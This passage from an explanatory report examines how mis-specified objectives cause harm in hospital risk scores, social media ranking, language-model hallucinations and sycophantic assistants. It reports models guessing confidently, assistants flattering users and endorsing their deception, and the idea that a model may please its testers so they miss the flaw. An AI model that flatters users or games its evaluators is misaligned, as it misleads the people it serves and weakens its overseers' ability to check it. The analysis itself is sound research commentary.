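But spending also depends on access to care, and Black patients had less of it. If two patients are equally sick but one has trouble getting appointments, that patient might cost $7,000 next year and the other $10,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly and selects everyone above $8,000 will offer extra help only to the patient with better access.

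*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the real algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A developer who checked the accuracy of these predictions for each group would have found nothing wrong. Yet correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, according to figures in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

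The remedy was to change the *label* (the quantity the algorithm learns to predict) to one that tracks medical need more closely. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. Developers may not need much data to find a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method for comparing three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) with only 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the available records.

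Obermeyer and colleagues examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and they warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who never see a doctor don't get diagnosed. Still, the algorithm is a very clear case of an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition is a patient whose past spending is low for how ill they are.

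### What people react to and what they want to see

"Need" has no obvious equivalent on social media, so researchers often ask users what they would like to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets provided a comparison, because an angry feed might simply reflect whom the person chose to follow.

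The tweets ranked by Twitter's formula expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after reading them and thought worse of their opponents, but also felt slightly happier. Overall, readers were slightly more likely to say they wanted to see the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18.

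In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

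The mismatch came mainly from replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains that people often replied to posts they objected to, and that the algorithm seemed to learn more from these replies than from the far more common likes. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Writing in Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, though Epstein told 404 Media that there might also be more right-wing content on X to object to.

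The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed that they did. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that provoke people into responding), and that X knew angry replies led people to see more of it. X then multiplied the reply predictor by fifteen for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check that figure without knowing how X counts ragebait. In the invented example, the same change would leave every prediction as it was but raise post B's score from 0.47 to 4.25, far above post A's.

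### How much ranking changes people's attitudes

Critics of ranked feeds worry more about lasting effects than about anger while reading. Many studies measure *affective polarisation*, the dislike that supporters of one party feel for the other side. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a mostly chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, removed political advertisements or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of the experiments found an effect on polarisation.

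Cunningham and colleagues report that, over three months, the chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. It also increased the share of untrustworthy content in what people saw by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Meta's usual ranking uses the quality of a post as well as predicted engagement, and the chronological feed removed both, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

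In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the null results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. As in the Meta experiments, people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change their political views. But people who switched the other way moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and had begun to follow more conservative activists.

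People who switch the ranking off mostly keep following the accounts they found through it, so an experiment that only switches it off may start too late to detect its influence. This supports the argument that short experiments miss slow effects, with two reservations. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they may react differently from other people because they had chosen it. Polarisation also didn't change in either direction.

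Short experiments could also miss effects on the whole market. If a platform changes the feed for a few thousand people, politicians and journalists still write for everybody else's feed. If the usual ranking rewards outrage, they may produce more of it, and people in both groups of the experiment will see it. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is plausible, but none of these experiments can measure how large the missing effect is.

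Some researchers have changed part of the ranking rather than replacing all of it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model identified posts with several signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others.

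People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. While reading, people who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry by about five points out of 100, and those who saw more felt angrier by about the same amount, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

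*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and much longer test, run around the 2024 US election. For up to six months, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the browser extension used in the test didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

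These experiments are good evidence that ranking affects how people feel about political opponents, but the measured effects are small. Stray and colleagues compare the effect they found to about two and a half years of the average rise in polarisation in the US. None of these effects is an injury in ISO's sense. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1 per cent change across all users may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. They give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless for most viewers but not for someone with an eating disorder.

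### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to add measures other than engagement to the ranking formula. Many platforms score posts for quality, for example by penalising clickbait. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks. After three months, viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment by leaving some quality terms out of the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

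Cunningham and colleagues also report that platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's change would probably have looked like a mistake in such a test, although its benefits appeared within months.

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so a model has to predict what everyone else would have said. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added such predictions to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. But the predictions can be poor, and one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be perfect. Answers also depend on the wording, and "Do you like this post?" gets different answers from "Is this post good for the world?" A predicted survey answer is still a proxy,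 though it may be a better one than a reply.

Ranking posts by what people say they want can also have unwelcome results. Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's tweets by what the person had said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less of this hostility and no longer showed people more from their own side. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so the results might be better or worse on a platform with millions of posts.

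Controls such as "see less like this" avoid the need to guess what users want, but on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use them. At Meta, only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, while 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when that was the default. Controls can still help people who never use them. Facebook trained a model on users' clicks on the small "X" that dismisses a post, and used its predictions in ranking. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent, and more people said that posts were worth their time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* endorsed the high weight that Twitter gave to negative feedback in 2023, because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort.

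Other researchers let people describe the feed they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set the values they wanted more or less of, and the resulting order was unrelated to that of the engagement feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. A formula like X's can't easily account for such judgements, because its predictions for each post don't depend on the other posts in the feed. X can adjust for variety afterwards, as it does with repeated authors, but somebody has to specify what kind of variety people need. Epstein acknowledges that feeds built on personal values could also become echo chambers.

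*Bridging* ranking deals with that risk by favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide, or that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Stray and colleagues found that a version that also demoted insulting and outraged posts reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding news from a range of credible sources had about the same effect.

Across the five alternatives, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The bridging version that demoted insults did not significantly worsen users' experiences. It looks like the best of the five, although the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish it from the version that only promoted bridging posts.

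### Who chose the objective

All these ranking systems appear to have worked as their developers specified, and versions without errors would have produced much the same rankings. The cases differ in what the developers wanted and what they knew. In the hospital case, the aim was to find people who needed help, and nobody benefited from overlooking sick patients, so the cost label was a case of insufficient specification.

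Amazon's search results are probably a similar case. Hoffmann describes an audit which found that searches for common vaccine terms ranked products containing misinformation above accurate ones. People who had interacted with the misleading products then saw more of them on their home page. Amazon wanted to promote popular and relevant products, and its software did so. Hoffmann calls this integration harm, but an engineer could equally say that the specification omitted the accuracy of health books. The audit shows how the software ranked products, but it can't establish what Amazon's managers knew.

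Hoffmann's category of harm by design also includes accusations that Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their rankings to favour their own products over those of competitors. The software could use the same kind of weighted sum, with one more term for products the company owns. If the accusations are true, the specification has no gap to fix, because the companies got the result they wanted.

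Social media companies are harder to classify. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Until a company learns this, a formula that rewards such posts is insufficiently specified. If the company keeps the formula afterwards, it is knowingly choosing its objective, even if it doesn't wish anyone harm. Whether the system is also misaligned depends on whose intentions count. In 2021, Facebook addressed part of the problem when it stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. X also changed its formula, though Bier's statement shows that the company understood the effect of angry replies before it did so.

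Experiments on users can't show what a company intended. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up a slightly larger share of political content in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one. Elon Musk owned X by then, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before he bought the platform. Ranking posts by predicted engagement might produce such a tilt without anyone intending it.

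A company may itself gain from changing its ranking formula. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos purely to get clicks and began to include watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run, so clicks had been a poor proxy even for what YouTube wanted. People spent more time on X with the alternative rankings, which suggests that X's formula was also a poor proxy, if X wanted time on the site. When a company declines to switch to a less harmful formula that would cost it money, the objective looks much more like a choice.

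To tell these situations apart, an investigator needs the company's experiments and its stated reasons for launching or rejecting a change. EU law requires audits of the largest platforms, but much of the public evidence about Facebook's decisions comes from leaked documents.

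## Assistants that answer beyond what they know

An assistant such as ChatGPT can write a fluent answer to a question it has no information about. Developers build such an assistant in two main steps. They train a *language model* to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people and automatic graders score highly. A confident false answer can be a normal result of both steps.

### Predicting text, then earning good ratings

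Developers call the first step *pretraining*. They collect an enormous amount of text, split it into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole text:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

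Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token. Training raises this probability for the texts in the collection. To write something new, the software repeatedly picks a likely token and adds it to the text.

The training objective measures how well the model predicts its training text and has no separate term for truth. After "The capital of France is", the model learns to predict "Paris" because many documents continue that way. It also learns that a date follows "was born on". If it has no information about the person, its best prediction spreads the probability over many dates, and the software still picks one.

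In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

In the second step, *post-training*, people compare or rate the model's answers. Developers usually train another model to predict those ratings, then adjust the assistant to earn higher predicted ratings. This makes the assistant much more useful, but a rating, like a click, is a proxy. A rater who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can easily tell whether an answer is direct or hesitant, but not whether the date is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *I-CALM* (2026) reports that training on human feedback can amplify overconfident language.

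The technology news site CNET used AI to write articles on personal finance, and according to Chen and colleagues, an internal review later found factual errors in more than half of them. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots up to June 2025. Users reported unreliable performance more often than any other kind of risk, including privacy and bias. However, Reddit users aren't typical of everyone, and a wrong answer is easier to notice than a leak of personal data.

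### Why true training text doesn't prevent false answers

Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind *hallucinations*. Errors in the training text cause some of them, but a pretrained model would make false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this by connecting the task of producing valid statements to the task of recognising them.

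Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If $E$ is the set of plausible errors and $|E|$ is their number, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

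$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate on the sorting test, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures *calibration*. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the real text that they make up. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

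A single birthday shows how the formula works. There are 365 possible dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the errors and wrong about the true date. Since valid statements make up half the test, its sorting error rate is one half, and $\delta$ is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula gives

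$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{364}-0\;\approx\;99.7\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364 in 365, also about 99.7 per cent. A calibrated model that gives the truth too little probability must give the rest to alternatives, nearly all of which are false.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements. But it would match the training text poorly, so $\delta$ would be large and the formula would not guarantee any errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that false answers are inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some questions have no available answer,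 but that a model can abstain.

The connection with sorting also helps predict which errors models will make. They rarely misspell words, because spelling follows regular patterns. Other errors occur because a model's technique is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. In ISO's terms, DeepSeek-V3 had a performance insufficiency, which a better technique removed.

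### Facts that appear only once

No technique can work out a birthday that follows no pattern and appears nowhere in the training text. Developers can estimate how often such missing facts will come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the text. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose a collection contains $N$ statements about people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything that people write on the subject. Shuffle them and set the last one aside. It concerns someone new only if that person appears nowhere else in the collection, which means that the person appears exactly once. Every statement is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new is

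$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of people who appear once. For a large collection, the chance that the next statement from outside concerns someone new is practically the same. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls this the *missing mass*. If 200 out of 1,000 statements concern people who appear only once, about 20 per cent of further statements will concern people the model has never met.

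When a calibrated model completes those statements with a date, it is almost always wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that also allows for training text containing "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\frac{N_1}{N}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for chance, and it matters more than the simple slogan suggests. With a million statements, 20 per cent of them seen once, and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8 per cent. With 100 million statements it guarantees 18 per cent.

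Consistent with the estimate, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data, whereas an ordinary person's date of death may appear in a single obituary. But models have also invented many academic references, even though authors, libraries and journals often repeat real ones. Kalai and colleagues attribute these invented references to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

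The mathematics also uses a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines the theory's 2024 predecessor, by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers separate valid statements from errors, but they assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Real text contains mistakes, so their lower limits on the error rate are probably too low.

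### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach the model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues ask why it hasn't done so reliably. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10 per cent sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, and most of these use the same scoring. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The instructions for the tenth, WildBench, suggest giving an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 points out of 10, and a fair answer with some factual errors 5 or 6.

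A model's accuracy score can hide how often it gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions such as when a named politician held office, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini 16.0 per cent. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8 per cent of the questions and GPT-5-mini to 20.8 per cent, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them.

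The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying out gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. At $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects. At 60 per cent confidence, a model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, since $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$. At 75 per cent it would break even, and at 90 per cent it would gain 0.6.

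With this penalty, o4-mini's answers on SimpleQA would score about −2.1 points per question and GPT-5-mini's about −0.5. This reverses their order, putting GPT-5-mini ahead, but a program that never answered would beat both. That comparison is a little harsh, because neither model had been told about a penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four larger models. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

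| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for wrong answers, because the models then used it to choose the better of their two answers. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. Without the check, they still answered too often, and at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored worse than if they had always abstained.

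### Would better scoring fix it?

These experiments show that common benchmarks reward guessing. They don't show how much of the problem the benchmarks cause, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark can matter. Developers use scores to choose which model to release, and some also train on the benchmark's questions. New scoring rules directly change what a model learns only if it is trained on those questions.

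Models may also fail to follow the rule and respond mainly to how the prompt is worded. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested stated thresholds on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

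Moon then trained one of these models to follow confidence thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1 per cent of questions, but when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words, it answered more than 93 per cent. An ordinary request for brevity was a triggering condition that made the model stop abstaining on most questions. A separate program that compared a corrected estimate of the model's confidence with the threshold gave more control. However, the program could do worse than always abstaining when Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another.

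Moon tested models far smaller than the leading ones, and the four larger models in the test did respond to the threshold, so the finding mostly shows that the remedy has limits. Developers can also directly reward models for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

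Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests commercial products without telling them the scoring rule. The products answer questions from a company's documents and lose four points for an error, so an answer is worthwhile only at 80 per cent confidence or more. This measures what customers get, but someone has to decide that 80 per cent is right for every question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little damage, while overstating how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. For an assistant that advises on medicines, the penalty is part of the specification, and the pharmacy would have to set it according to the harm a wrong answer could do.

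### How often current models answer wrongly

Error rates vary widely with the question and the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models still classified the species in about a third of all replies. The rate was 92 per cent for the worst model, 2.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 0.5 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which did best, so abstaining evidently doesn't require the largest model. But because every species was fake, a model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly.

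Reports also calculate error rates from different totals. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 with 57 per cent accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and that its hallucination rate was close to 90 per cent. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, so the two figures together imply that the model answered a little under four in ten of all questions wrongly.

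A model can also be wrong when it has all the information it needs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark from November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

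The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the question variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 86 per cent. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Much of this fall is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Someone who uses an assistant for a routine job every day needs it to be right consistently.

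Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the error occurs before the reasoning starts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Like the car that mistakes a sign for a vehicle, the assistant misreads what is in front of it. Rewarding "I don't know" will help only if the model can tell that it has misread the picture.

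*Humanity's First Exam* kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Because the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots, its results are not error rates for everyday questions. They are better evidence that such weak spots persist in the strongest models than of how often a user will encounter one.

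### When an assistant agrees too readily

Training on human feedback can also teach an assistant *sycophancy*, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* attributes sycophancy to this training and warns that it is especially dangerous when scientists ask an assistant to criticise their interpretation of a result.

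On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual automatic tests, and users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI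 went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

A controlled study from later that year suggests why the trial with users did not reveal the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. People who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so thumbs-up ratings would have favoured the harmful version.

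*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with political topics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

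An assistant can mislead in this way without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an assistant's help. Someone who suspects that the rule is "numbers rising by two" and sees only examples that fit becomes more confident without getting any closer to the answer. Participants who received examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often. An ordinary chatbot with no instruction to flatter hindered people about as much as one told to agree.

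These experiments randomly assigned people to different assistants, so they are good evidence of cause and effect. But they mostly measured opinions and intentions after brief use, and can't show what happens to a friendship or a person's health over months. Researchers need other kinds of study to find out whether people come to rely on such an assistant too much or learn less with it.

Some US states allege much more serious harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it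 has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The experiments on sycophancy make it plausible that an assistant could reinforce a false belief, but they don't establish what happened to the people in these complaints. Liability also depends on further legal questions.

### A gap in the specification or misalignment?

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update. By that standard, the updated model deviated from what OpenAI wanted, even though it did well on the thumbs-up reward. False answers involve the same conflict between written rules and scores. Kalai and colleagues note that the Model Spec ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, whereas an accuracy score gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer.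 In both cases, the scores were incomplete specifications because they left out something that the written rules contained.

Limited capability partly explains why assistants give answers they have no basis for, but it explains little of why they flatter users. Rewards cannot teach an assistant a birthday it has never encountered, though they can teach it to abstain or search. A flattering assistant usually has what it needs to answer frankly, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored gave more balanced answers.

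Shah and colleagues call learned flattery misalignment, and the term also fits the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI hadn't intended the result. The reward was incompletely specified, and the model learned a tendency to flatter from it. An engineer looking for a repair will find it more useful to call the problem a specification gap, since that points to the reward. Calling it misalignment becomes important if the tendency persists after developers correct the reward. A model that has learned to please whoever judges it may also please its testers, who could then miss the problem. OpenAI could return to an earlier version within days, but a developer whose earlier versions had all learned from the same ratings would have to retrain the model.

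## Relying on people to catch the errors

Many developers know that their systems make mistakes and expect people to correct them. Drivers are supposed to watch the road, doctors to question a risk score, and users to check an assistant's answer before they act on it. In the Tempe crash, the operator was the last safeguard and wasn't watching the road. Whether a system's limits hurt anyone therefore depends partly on how well people do this job, which its design can make easier or harder.

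### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO defines *misuse* as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The definition includes lapses such as falling asleep, but not deliberately altering the system or using it with intent to cause harm. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, including misuse caused by overconfidence in the system. It excludes "feature abuse", ISO's term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

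*Direct misuse* is misuse that helps cause the system's hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. In ISO's account of how a system's limits lead to harm, the driver's action is a triggering condition or part of one, as is low sun on a road sign.

*Indirect misuse* makes harm from a system's hazardous behaviour more likely or more severe, without causing the behaviour itself. If a driver falls asleep while a hands-free motorway assistant is steering, the assistant makes the same errors as before, but nobody corrects them. Unbuckling a seat belt in a self-driving car is also indirect misuse, because a crash would then injure the passenger more badly.

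ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency also covers a system's inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects. In ISO's example, a car has a motorway assistant that the driver must supervise, and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Under one condition, the assistant steers along a wrong path, and under another, the camera fails to detect that the driver has stopped watching. ISO doesn't name the conditions, but they could be glare that hides the lane markings and a driver wearing sunglasses. Harm occurs only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive, because an attentive driver would steer back, and a camera that detected the lapse could alert the driver in time.

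Invented figures show how much protection this gives. Suppose the car takes a wrong path once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the camera misses 10 per cent of the lapses. If the three are independent, the rate of uncorrected errors per hour is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.05\times 0.10=\frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

But drivers put on sunglasses in the same low sun that hides the lane markings. If the camera misses half of all lapses in that light, and most wrong paths occur then, the rate rises to about one in 40,000 hours. A developer who tested the camera and the steering separately could easily miss this.

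The 5 per cent can also change, because a driver who hasn't had to correct the car for months will probably look away more often.

### Why a more reliable system can be harder to supervise

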